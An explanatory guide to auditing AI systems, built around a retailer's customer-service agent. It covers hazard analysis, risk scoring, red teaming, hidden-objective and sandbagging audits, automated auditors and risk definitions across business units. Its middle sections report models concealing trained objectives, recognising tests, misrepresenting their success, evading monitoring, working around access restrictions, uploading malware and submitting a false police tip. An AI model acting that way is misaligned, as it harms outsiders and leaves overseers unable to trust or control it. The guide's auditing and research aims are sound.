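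Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA revealed all the causes that older methods did, and many more, at much lower cost. But they developed STPA, and a comparison on an AI system was less one-sided. For *Beyond the ML Model*, the lead author applied FMEA and STPA to three stages of the image generator, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. FMEA yielded 47 failure modes and STPA yielded 47 unsafe control actions, but the kinds of problem differed. With STPA, the researchers also noticed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use.

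The equal totals suggest that STPA is better used alongside FMEA than in place of it, but they don't prove that the methods are equally productive, because the lists were incomplete and the same person led both analyses. The researchers advise starting with STPA, because the relationships in a system are often harder to change than its components. An auditor with only a few days to assess the agent could apply STPA to refunds and access to personal data, then use FMEA or guide words on the steps that look most dangerous. STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, so it describes an approval step better than the informal influence colleagues have on each other.

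### Judging likelihood and severity

For each hazard, the auditor should write down who could be harmed, what they would lose, how many people it could affect and whether anyone could undo the damage. Estimating likelihood is harder, especially for rare events. If the auditor reads 2,000 randomly chosen conversations and the agent reveals no addresses, dividing 3 by 2,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.15%, with 95% confidence, on the share of conversations in which it does. If the agent handles 400,000 conversations a year, that limit still allows for disclosures in up to 600 of them.

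Many analysts use scores instead. In FMEA, they commonly rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a 10 for detection means the failure is least likely to be noticed. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

Suppose the agent could reveal a customer's new address to a violent former partner. The auditor scores this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which multiply to 90. The agent also sometimes gives the wrong delivery date, which the auditor scores 3, 6 and 5. These also multiply to 90, even though the first failure could get someone killed and the second could make someone wait an afternoon for a parcel.

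Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are ranks. An occurrence score of 6 means more frequent than a score of 2, but not necessarily three times as frequent. On some scales, a single step could mean a tenfold increase. Small disagreements can also reverse the order. If a colleague persuades the auditor to lower the detection score for the address from 5 to 4, the product falls to 72, below that of the wrong delivery date. An auditee that must act only on products above 100 therefore has good reason to dispute single points.

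Having a language model assign the scores doesn't solve this. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models can help draft an FMEA faster and suggest new failures, but that they estimate the three scores inconsistently and people need to check their work.

The auditor should preferably judge severity, likelihood and detectability separately, and sort harms by severity first. Any harm that could kill or seriously injure someone, or be irreversible, should get its own decision even if it seems unlikely. Among harms of similar severity, the auditor can compare likelihoods, stating each as a range with the evidence for it, such as "between one and ten cases a year, based on two complaints". If a harm is hard to detect, that is a reason to add monitoring and to distrust a low estimate of its likelihood.

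For the address, the retailer could require an identity check or remove the agent's access to addresses. Tracking complaints may be enough for the delivery dates. A named person at the retailer should decide whether to accept each remaining risk, and the options should include not using the system.

### Examining the existing controls

The auditor next considers what would prevent each serious hazard from causing harm, who would notice if it did, and how soon. A control that works well against one hazard may do nothing about another. For example, a refund limit reduces theft but doesn't protect anyone's address.

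Several controls can also depend on the same thing. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries that malfunctioned in 2013. A system for clearing smoke should have limited the danger, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. The retailer might have a similar weakness if the approving employee and the fraud team both rely on the courier's record, because one wrong entry would defeat both checks. To find out, the auditor could enter a false delivery record in a test account and see whether anyone notices.

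### Deciding when to stop

The audit plan should state when to stop. A reasonable point is when the auditor has covered every part of the drawing and every affected group, and the last few interviews have revealed no new serious hazard. Even then, the auditor should try one more kind of source. Six employees may stop raising new problems because they all do the same job, and the first courier the auditor interviews may then raise three.

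Two analysts who work separately can also use the overlap between their lists. Suppose one finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards. If that is also the share of all hazards that the second analyst found, there are about 30 in total:

Estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both analysts will tend to notice the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A large estimate of what remains is a good reason to continue, but a small one doesn't prove that the search is complete.

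The auditor should also say when to repeat the assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that it can be difficult to tell when a system has changed enough to need a new assessment, so organisations often also set a fixed date for one. The retailer could reassess the agent whenever it changes the language model or gives the agent a new power, and at least once a year.

### How often published audits use these methods

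*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about AI audits that examine how a system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. Each document could contain more than one type of result. Quantitative metrics appeared in 53.4% of the documents, descriptive statements in 41.4%, pass/fail or similar categorical outcomes in 34.5%, and sets of questions in only 17.2%.

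In the review, 44.8% of the documents involved experts in the field where the system operates, such as radiologists for medical imaging. This figure is only a rough indication of how often auditors relied on expert judgement, because the review has no category for such judgement and the experts sometimes set the audit's expectations and sometimes interpreted its results.

Davis and colleagues associate question sets with exploring risks, and measurements with checking whether suspected risks are real. Some of the audits began with a risk assessment to decide what to test. Many documents, however, reported a model's accuracy as if it were the performance of the whole system, which is the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe.

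The percentages reflect research more than auditors' daily work, because nearly two-thirds of the documents conceptualised or proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. The researchers searched the databases in November 2024, before much of the recent work on AI agents.

### Signs of a poor open review

The easiest failure to spot is a report that makes confident claims without evidence. In SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*, Matt Honea, the security chief of Hippocratic AI, complains about questionnaires with 300 questions, many of which begin "describe your approach to". He argues that nobody can tell the answers of a vendor with a good safety programme from those of a vendor with a good technical writer. He would require an artefact, such as a log, a configuration file or a test report, to support every answer. If the retailer's manager says that staff monitor the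 agent closely, the auditor should ask for the last three alerts and the record of how staff responded.

Honea would go further and cut or rewrite any question that can be answered only with an essay. This is good advice for a vendor questionnaire, but in an open-ended review it would remove the questions most likely to reveal something new. The employee first mentioned the blank records in a story, and the auditor found the artefact afterwards.

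The auditor's own blind spots are harder to see. One sign is that everyone who rated the harms has a similar job or background. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several analysts, chosen to differ from one another, do the analysis and compare their lists. Affected people should also help to rank the harms. Staff at the retailer might call wrong advice about returns a minor problem, but a customer who missed the deadline for returning a €900 refrigerator probably would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts two official methods: Canada's government has the project team answer 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, whereas a method for Britain's National Health Service uses a panel of patients, doctors and nurses.

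Some reviews find only familiar risks, such as that the agent may be biased, invent facts or leak data. The auditor could have listed these before the review began. A useful finding identifies the step at which the problem occurs and the people it affects. To find such problems, the auditor can apply the guide words to every important step, read complaints and records of near misses, and ask what has changed since the retailer designed its safeguards.

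Finally, the auditee may have set the scope. Warning signs include interviewees whom the auditee selected, a demonstration account instead of the live system, and a scope that excludes payments. Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the review by Davis and colleagues took an internal approach, where this danger is greatest. The auditor should choose interviewees from the full staff list, ask to observe an ordinary working day, and record every refusal and the reason for it. Some limits are unavoidable. The university researchers who audited pymetrics had to restrict their work to one product because they couldn't get the access they needed to examine the others. They considered it just as important to understand what they were not auditing. If the retailer refuses access to its payment records, the auditor should report refunds as unexamined, even if the interviews about them went well.

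## Testing a model for problems nobody has listed

In a hazard analysis of the customer-service agent, the language model is one box in a diagram. An auditor can't diagram the inside of that box the same way, because the developer trained the model on examples instead of specifying what it should do in each situation. To find out how the model behaves, the auditor has to test it, including in ways that no requirement mentions.

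### Why a benchmark misses unlisted problems

Like other fixed criteria, a benchmark covers only the problems its designers thought of, and it can miss others because of its inputs or its scoring. Suppose a benchmark tests the agent with 1,000 English questions about returns and scores whether each answer gives the right deadline. It can't detect that the agent gives wrong deadlines in Polish. It also misses an answer that gives the right deadline but includes another customer's order number, even though the number is visible in the output. Adding 9,000 questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but wouldn't reveal either problem.

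Developers depend on such tests too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four serious incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In a September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that could not be solved within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added one, which should help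 with this problem in later models but not with problems that nobody has thought of yet.

### Exploratory red teaming

Anyone who runs a benchmark should get much the same result, but exploratory red teaming depends on a varied group of testers. The retailer's auditor might recruit a courier, a former fraud investigator, someone who writes Polish better than English, and a customer whose return the retailer recently refused.

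Each tester gets a role, an aim and a time limit, but no script. For example, a tester might pose as a customer who has lost access to the email address on an order, and spend 90 minutes trying to change the delivery address while following up anything odd. The auditor should withhold the list of known faults from most testers at first, since people who have read it tend to find the same faults again.

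One score per question may be enough to record for a benchmark, but an exploratory tester should save the whole conversation, the versions of the model and its instructions, every action the agent took, and a note of what seemed wrong. The log should include sessions in which the tester found nothing, so that people can later distinguish areas where testing found no problems from areas nobody tested.

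Suppose a tester complains about a late parcel and asks for an apology in verse, and the agent adds a voucher code that doesn't exist. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so the auditor replays the conversation 20 times and gets an invented code in six of them. The auditor then removes one detail at a time. The codes still appear without the request for verse but stop without the late parcel, so the fault probably concerns compensation rather than verse.

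Testers can also explore the ranking tool, although they can't converse with it. They can take an ordinary application, change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the date format or the name of a hobby, and see whether the score changes.

### A blind test of the auditors

It is hard to judge how well an open search works, because nobody knows what it missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault and asking people to look for it without telling them what it is.

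In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give whatever answers a reward model (a second model that scores answers during training) would rate highly. They first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

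Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

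The result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but only one team lacked that access, so it is unclear whether access, skill or luck made the difference. The fault was also unusually easy to trace, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A fault that arises by accident may not be described in the training data.

### Success rates on 56 models

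People can't play this game twice with the same model, because they know the answer after the first round. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 models to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a more effective method for half of each group.

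In each run, the investigator questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. The table gives the success rates for some of these tools, each provided in addition to ordinary chat.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
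| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied replies whose opening words the investigator's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, an extra language model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, the success rate stayed at about 35%. One reason is that it often left available techniques unused, never trying plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

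A model's training affected the success rate as much as the auditor's tools did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of model best resembles a future one with a fault nobody planted, so an auditor shouldn't quote 58% as the chance of finding a real problem.

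The scoring was also generous. The investigator knew that there was a planted behaviour to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A language model's developer would soon stop listening to an auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them false.

### How access affects what an auditor can find

The human team that had only the model's replies failed, yet the best tools in *AuditBench* used only the model's text. Two facts partly reconcile these results. The successful human teams had the training data, which none of the tools in *AuditBench* gave the investigator. The investigator was also poor at using evidence from inside the model. In one case, a sparse autoencoder highlighted patterns about the format of programming problems, which pointed directly to the hidden behaviour of cheating on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about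 puzzles and missed it.

Tools for examining or changing a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training against confession. They can still supply a useful lead, as they did with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced patterns related to AI governance. But supplying the opening words of many replies worked in 15 of 16 runs, without access to internals.

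"Outputs only" can therefore mean different things. An auditor with a suitable programming interface can write the start of the agent's reply or make the underlying model continue plain text, which a customer typing into the retailer's chat window can't do.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that control can add. The researchers wanted to find out which topics a model refuses to discuss without listing them beforehand. They wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would continue with topics it normally avoids, then checked which of these it refused and used them to prompt for more. They tried the method on Tülu 3, whose safety training data is public, so they could check the results against it. Within 1,000 prompts, the method recovered 31 of 36 topics. The retailer could use a similar method to learn whether its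 agent refuses to discuss product recalls, for example.

Even with this control, some faults may be impossible to detect from outside the model. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test of ability, can look just like one that lacks the ability if auditors see only its answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), access to outputs was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

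An auditor of the customer-service agent should at least ask the language model's provider for control over the start of replies and for a description of the training data. If the provider refuses, the auditor can still test the agent thoroughly, but shouldn't conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour.

### Automated auditors

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers also use language models to test other language models. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. As Anthropic describes it, the process has three stages:

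1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore. For the retailer, it might be: "Pose as a customer who received a refund by mistake, and find out whether the agent hides the error from its manager."
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target model. It can play the customer, invent tools such as a refund system and simulate their results, or go back several messages and try another approach.
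3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as deception of the user. People can then read the transcripts that look most worrying.

Anthropic reported that the first trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds in January. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each ran all 181 seeds on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models from different companies scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results among the models of the time. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly did something nobody had requested and misrepresented it when questioned.

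These scores are useful for comparing models, but their absolute size means little, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose 18 of 180 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive someone, and it scores 1 on half of those and 0 on everything else. Its average is 0.05. Adding 18 more seeds of the same kind would raise the average to 0.09, even if the model behaved as before.

Version 3.0 followed in May 2026. That month, Anthropic also transferred the project to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit organisation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes the transfer will make the results more credible. The new version lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately, and connects Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model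 has in real use. This matters to the retailer, which needs to know how the model behaves with its own refund instructions.

Petri's main weakness as an open search is that someone must still write the seeds. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes it as a way to test "concrete alignment hypotheses". The auditor model improvises within each situation, but the seeds determine the topics, much as a list of rights does in a structured inquiry.

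Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of transcripts from Petri's first version, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The investigator got better at spotting models that agree with users who are wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it got worse at spotting models that withhold information to protect animals, with 37 successes instead of 60. With the summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions on ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. A human auditor could be distracted in the same way, and might do better to explore the model before reading the automated results.

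Judge models make mistakes as well, so an auditor should also read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts.

### Estimating how many failures are still new

An auditor can use the log of failures to help decide whether to continue. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a type not yet in the log:

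Chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of failures

If 100 logged failures include 12 types that appear only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12%. For each of those 12 failures, the other 99 include none of the same type, so it would have been new if it had come last.

The 12% is the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. If one conversation in 20 produces a failure, the chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 5% of 12%, or 0.6%. The 12% is also a rough estimate. If five types appear exactly twice in the log, a standard approximation gives it a 95% range of about 3% to 21%. It also doesn't measure severity, since a new type could be anything from a misspelt product name to a leaked address.

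The calculation assumes that testers keep searching in the same way and that one failure doesn't lead to the next, but people rarely work like that. Suppose the log has 60 failures and 12 one-off types, which gives an estimate of 20%. If a tester then repeats a familiar trick 40 times, the total rises to 100 and the estimate falls to 12%, even though the repeats revealed nothing new. Counting each trick only once per tester reduces this problem.

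The estimate also depends on how the auditor labels the problems. If the auditor decides that eight of the 12 one-offs are versions of a common type, such as invented promises, the estimate drops to 4%. Two people should therefore agree on the types before anyone calculates the estimate.

The estimate gives almost no information about problems that the testers can't elicit. If every tester poses as a customer, they can't log a fault that occurs only when the user claims to work for the retailer. They could record 1,000 failures with no one-offs, which would make the estimate zero even though the fault still existed.

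*AuditBench* includes a model of this kind. It gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely identified this behaviour through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users from Anthropic, and the investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

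An auditor can look for such a gap by having a few testers use a different method. If the estimate is that 12% of further failures will be new types, about two of the first 15 failures they find should be new. If nine are, the estimate applies only to failures the old method finds.

### Models that behave differently in a test

Testers can also miss a fault because the model recognises the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to report full results for tests meant to provoke blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations.

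Newer models more often recognise that they are being tested. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's conclusions.

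In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report a study at OpenAI of tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use, contrary to the obvious assumption that models behave better when they recognise a test.

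They then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its performance improved substantially when they told it the correct objective of the evaluation, and worsened substantially when they told it a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. So a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would heed in real use. An auditor should check what purpose a model infers for a test, as well as whether it detects that it is being tested.

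A model can make the reverse mistake and treat real surroundings as a test. In one of the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

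Making a test more realistic can make models less likely to recognise it as a test, but it can also hide the behaviour the test is meant to reveal. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that has the auditor model rewrite implausible messages. These changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, but some models also took fewer actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among routine material. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't show that a model is safer.

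### Searching records of real use

An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by examining what a model has already done in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. The retailer could search its agent's conversations for similar false claims. But records of ordinary use may contain few rare or extreme situations, so they can't replace deliberate testing.

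Searches also miss problems. Anthropic found the first three cybersecurity incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan left out some transcripts from exercises with internet access. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, and the company noticed them only while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

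Less severe cases appeared in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action the company observed. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

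In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on 28 September, and the police learned of it only when the company told them in October.

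Before this incident, nobody would have had reason to put false murder tips on a list of forbidden actions. Random web pages put the model in a situation that a test designer would probably not have invented, and the logs recorded what it did. But nobody discovered the tip for ten weeks. An auditor who lets a model act on real systems should have someone review its actions within days, and should block any actions that could affect outsiders.

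Anthropic has suspended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects the public, which has to come first, but makes the evaluations less like real use. Some unexpected behavior may now go unnoticed until customers are using the model.

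## One audit across business units that define risk differently

When testers find that the customer-service agent invents voucher codes, someone still has to decide how serious the problem is. The retailer's customer-care department may focus on the customers who were misled, while its finance department may focus on the cost of honouring the codes. Each department has its own risk definition, which covers what counts as a harm, to whom, and how likely or severe it must be to matter. The two departments may therefore mean different things when they tell an auditor that something is "high risk".

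A harmonised audit applies one procedure to several business units so that readers can compare the results. The drug company AstraZeneca attempted something close to this in 2021, and researchers observed the attempt.

### AstraZeneca's 2021 audit

AstraZeneca employed more than 76,000 people in business areas that operated independently. In November 2020, its board published five principles for the ethical use of data and AI, covering privacy and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and benefit to people and society. Each business area could govern its AI systems in its own way, as long as it followed the principles.

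In the last quarter of 2021, an outside professional services firm assessed how far the company had adopted them. Mökander and Floridi describe the audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then examined selected AI projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not test any models. This surprised some employees, and one asked what a discussion of assumptions and documentation had to do with AI.

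The auditors judged the company against fixed principles, but they avoided yes/no checklists. They asked, for example, whether the company had rules about when and how to use AI, and what evidence could show that a system was fair. One auditor told the researchers that the best information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions". Most of the work was open-ended because the principles determined little more than the topics.

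The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly what one employee works in a year. Mökander and Floridi still call it relatively light-touch. About four full-time staff had also been introducing AI governance across the company during 2020 and 2021.

Mökander observed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each. The interviews were part of his research, not the audit. AstraZeneca funded his doctorate through a studentship that the University of Oxford administered, and this arrangement helped him get access. In his thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), he adds that staff often asked him how to handle problems with the audit, and that he referred them to sources without giving his own opinion.

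These ties are a reason for caution, although the account does include unflattering details. For instance, parts of the company had still not heard of its AI compliance document during the audit. A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not measure whether the audit changed any AI system. The case is therefore better evidence of the difficulties of such an audit than of how to solve them.

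One difficulty was that business areas understood risk differently. Many research employees worked directly with patients and their data, and typically thought of risk as harm to patients. One interviewee said that colleagues with a data protection background immediately thought of privacy breaches when they heard "AI ethics". Commercial staff mostly used analytics software as a means to an end, and typically saw risk in financial or contractual terms. Mökander and Floridi don't report how many people held each view, so the contrast between research and commercial staff is an observer's impression.

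AstraZeneca's classification allowed both views. It rated each AI system as low, medium or high risk, based on how far the system acted without human judgement and what risks it posed to people and to the organisation. A research team could focus on the risks to people and a sales team on the risks to the organisation, and both could say they had followed the rules.

### Two recommendations from one case

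Mökander and Floridi recommend harmonising compliance audits across business areas and adapting risk audits to how each area understands risk. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, published about five months later, appears to recommend nearly the reverse. Mökander and colleagues argue that laws vary between countries and sectors, so a multinational can't always check all its parts against the same substantive standards. They consider harmonised risk audits "both possible and desirable", because such audits let local managers justify their own choices. Three of the five authors were AstraZeneca employees, and the team had helped introduce the governance it described.

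Much of the conflict disappears once the procedure of an audit is separated from its content. The procedure includes the questions, the sampling, and the rules for evidence and grading. The content is the set of criteria or harms that the auditor considers. The later paper's objection to uniform compliance audits concerns content, since a French consumer law does not bind a shop in Canada. The paper also accepts that units can adapt risk audits to their own understanding of risk. An auditor could follow most of both recommendations by dividing the work like this:

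| | Same in every unit | May differ between units |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Company-wide rules, sampling, standards of evidence, grading of failures | Local laws and contracts |
| Risk audit | Opening questions, records to keep, scale of consequences | Harms that a unit adds, follow-up questions, people to interview |

Some disagreement remains. Mökander and Floridi wrote that auditors should adapt the procedures of a risk audit, not only its content. At AstraZeneca, the auditors kept the same control objective (the result that a control is meant to secure) everywhere but varied how they verified it. Mökander repeated the recommendation in his thesis, which also cites the later paper, so he may not have seen a conflict.

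Neither paper compares the results of different approaches, and one audit could hardly settle the matter. But when comparing units, it makes sense to keep the procedure as constant as possible, because otherwise a longer list of problems in one unit may reflect only a longer interview. The evidence can still vary, since a team that built its own system can show the auditor its test records, while a team that bought one may have only a contract and the vendor's report.

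### Two definitions of risk

Units also disagree because two respectable definitions of risk are in use. ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition with its notes, which explain that an effect can be positive or negative and that objectives can apply at different levels. A laboratory and a sales department have different objectives, so the same AI system can pose different risks to each without either being mistaken. (A third edition of the guide is in development at ISO.)

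The EU's AI Act instead ties risk to harm. Its *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A 2024 European Commission presentation, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, contrasts the two approaches and notes that the uncertainty-based definition includes favourable deviations. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals.

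CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management excludes risks faced by organisations. It defines harm as injury, damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these.

The choice of definition can reverse a rating. Suppose the customer-service agent wrongly refuses valid refunds worth €80,000 a year. A finance department whose objective is to cut costs could record this as a favourable effect, even though customers have lost the money. If the agent reads out a customer's address to a stranger and nobody notices, the retailer may still meet all its objectives. Under the draft standard, this is still a harm, because interfering with someone's privacy is enough without further damage. Refunds for parcels that did arrive cost the retailer money, but they aren't a harm under the draft standard because they don't injure anyone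 or interfere with their rights.

Two business units could adopt the same definition of risk and still tolerate very different amounts of it, because the draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels.

### A procedure for one organisation

An organisation can let its units keep their own definitions and still compare their ratings if it takes seven steps:

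1. Agree on the control objectives. For the agent, one might be that no customer's personal data reaches another person. One unit could secure this with an identity check and another by removing the agent's access to the data.
2. Have each unit write down its risk definition, including the harms, the people affected and the threshold. An unwritten definition can shift whenever a rating becomes inconvenient.
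3. Put the consequences on a common scale, with a column for harm to people and another for loss to the organisation.
4. Write reference cases, which are short examples with an agreed rating and the reason for it.
5. Rate some systems jointly. Each unit should rate them alone first, so that the more powerful one doesn't decide the result, and then explain its ratings to the other.
6. Set a minimum that no unit may waive, such as a complete log of the agent's payments.
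7. Give a central body the right to change a unit's rating.

AstraZeneca used examples to show which systems its AI rules covered. The rules applied to an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not to an ordinary statistical test used in data analysis. The company also set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI. If such a board sees only the systems that business units have rated high-risk, it can't catch those wrongly rated low, so the central body should also examine systems with low ratings.

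It needs a full inventory to find those systems. AstraZeneca had none, and its auditors depended on the business areas to identify projects for the in-depth reviews. The retailer's auditor could compile a rough list from software invoices, cloud accounts and requests for access to customer data, and then ask each unit what was missing.

### The customer-service agent as rated by two units

Suppose the retailer's finance and customer-care departments both rate the agent. Finance defines risk as an unplanned loss to the company, and customer care defines it as harm to a customer. After some argument they agree on this scale:

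| Level | Harm to a person | Loss to the retailer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annoyance that the retailer can put right within a day | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | Loss of money or service that the retailer can make good | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 3 | Exposure of private information, or a loss that the retailer can't make good | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 4 | Death or serious injury | Over €1 million |

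Losing a million euros and a person's death share a row because the retailer examines both possibilities with the same thoroughness, not because it considers them equally bad. A system's overall level is the higher of its levels in the two columns, so a unit can't offset harm to a customer against money saved. The departments judge likelihood separately, as in the hazard analysis.

The departments then apply the scale to three known failures.

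| Failure | Finance's own rating | Customer care's own rating | Level on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for parcels that arrived, costing €60,000 a year | Medium | Low | 2 |
| Refusal of valid refunds worth €80,000 a year | Low | Medium | 2 |
| Disclosure of a customer's address | Low | High | 3 or 4 |

Finance had given the disclosure of the address a low rating because it expected a small fine at most. On the common scale, the disclosure is at least level 3, since the column for people mentions private information. Customer care argues for level 4 because the stranger could be a violent former partner. Finance replies that most such strangers would be harmless. Both are right, and they can't agree on a level until someone decides whether to rate the typical outcome or the worst credible one.

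The retailer rates by the worst credible outcome and records the decision as a reference case. Any system that can reveal a home address to the wrong person is at level 4, even if nobody has complained. Another unit that later proposes an agent to schedule deliveries can look up that case.

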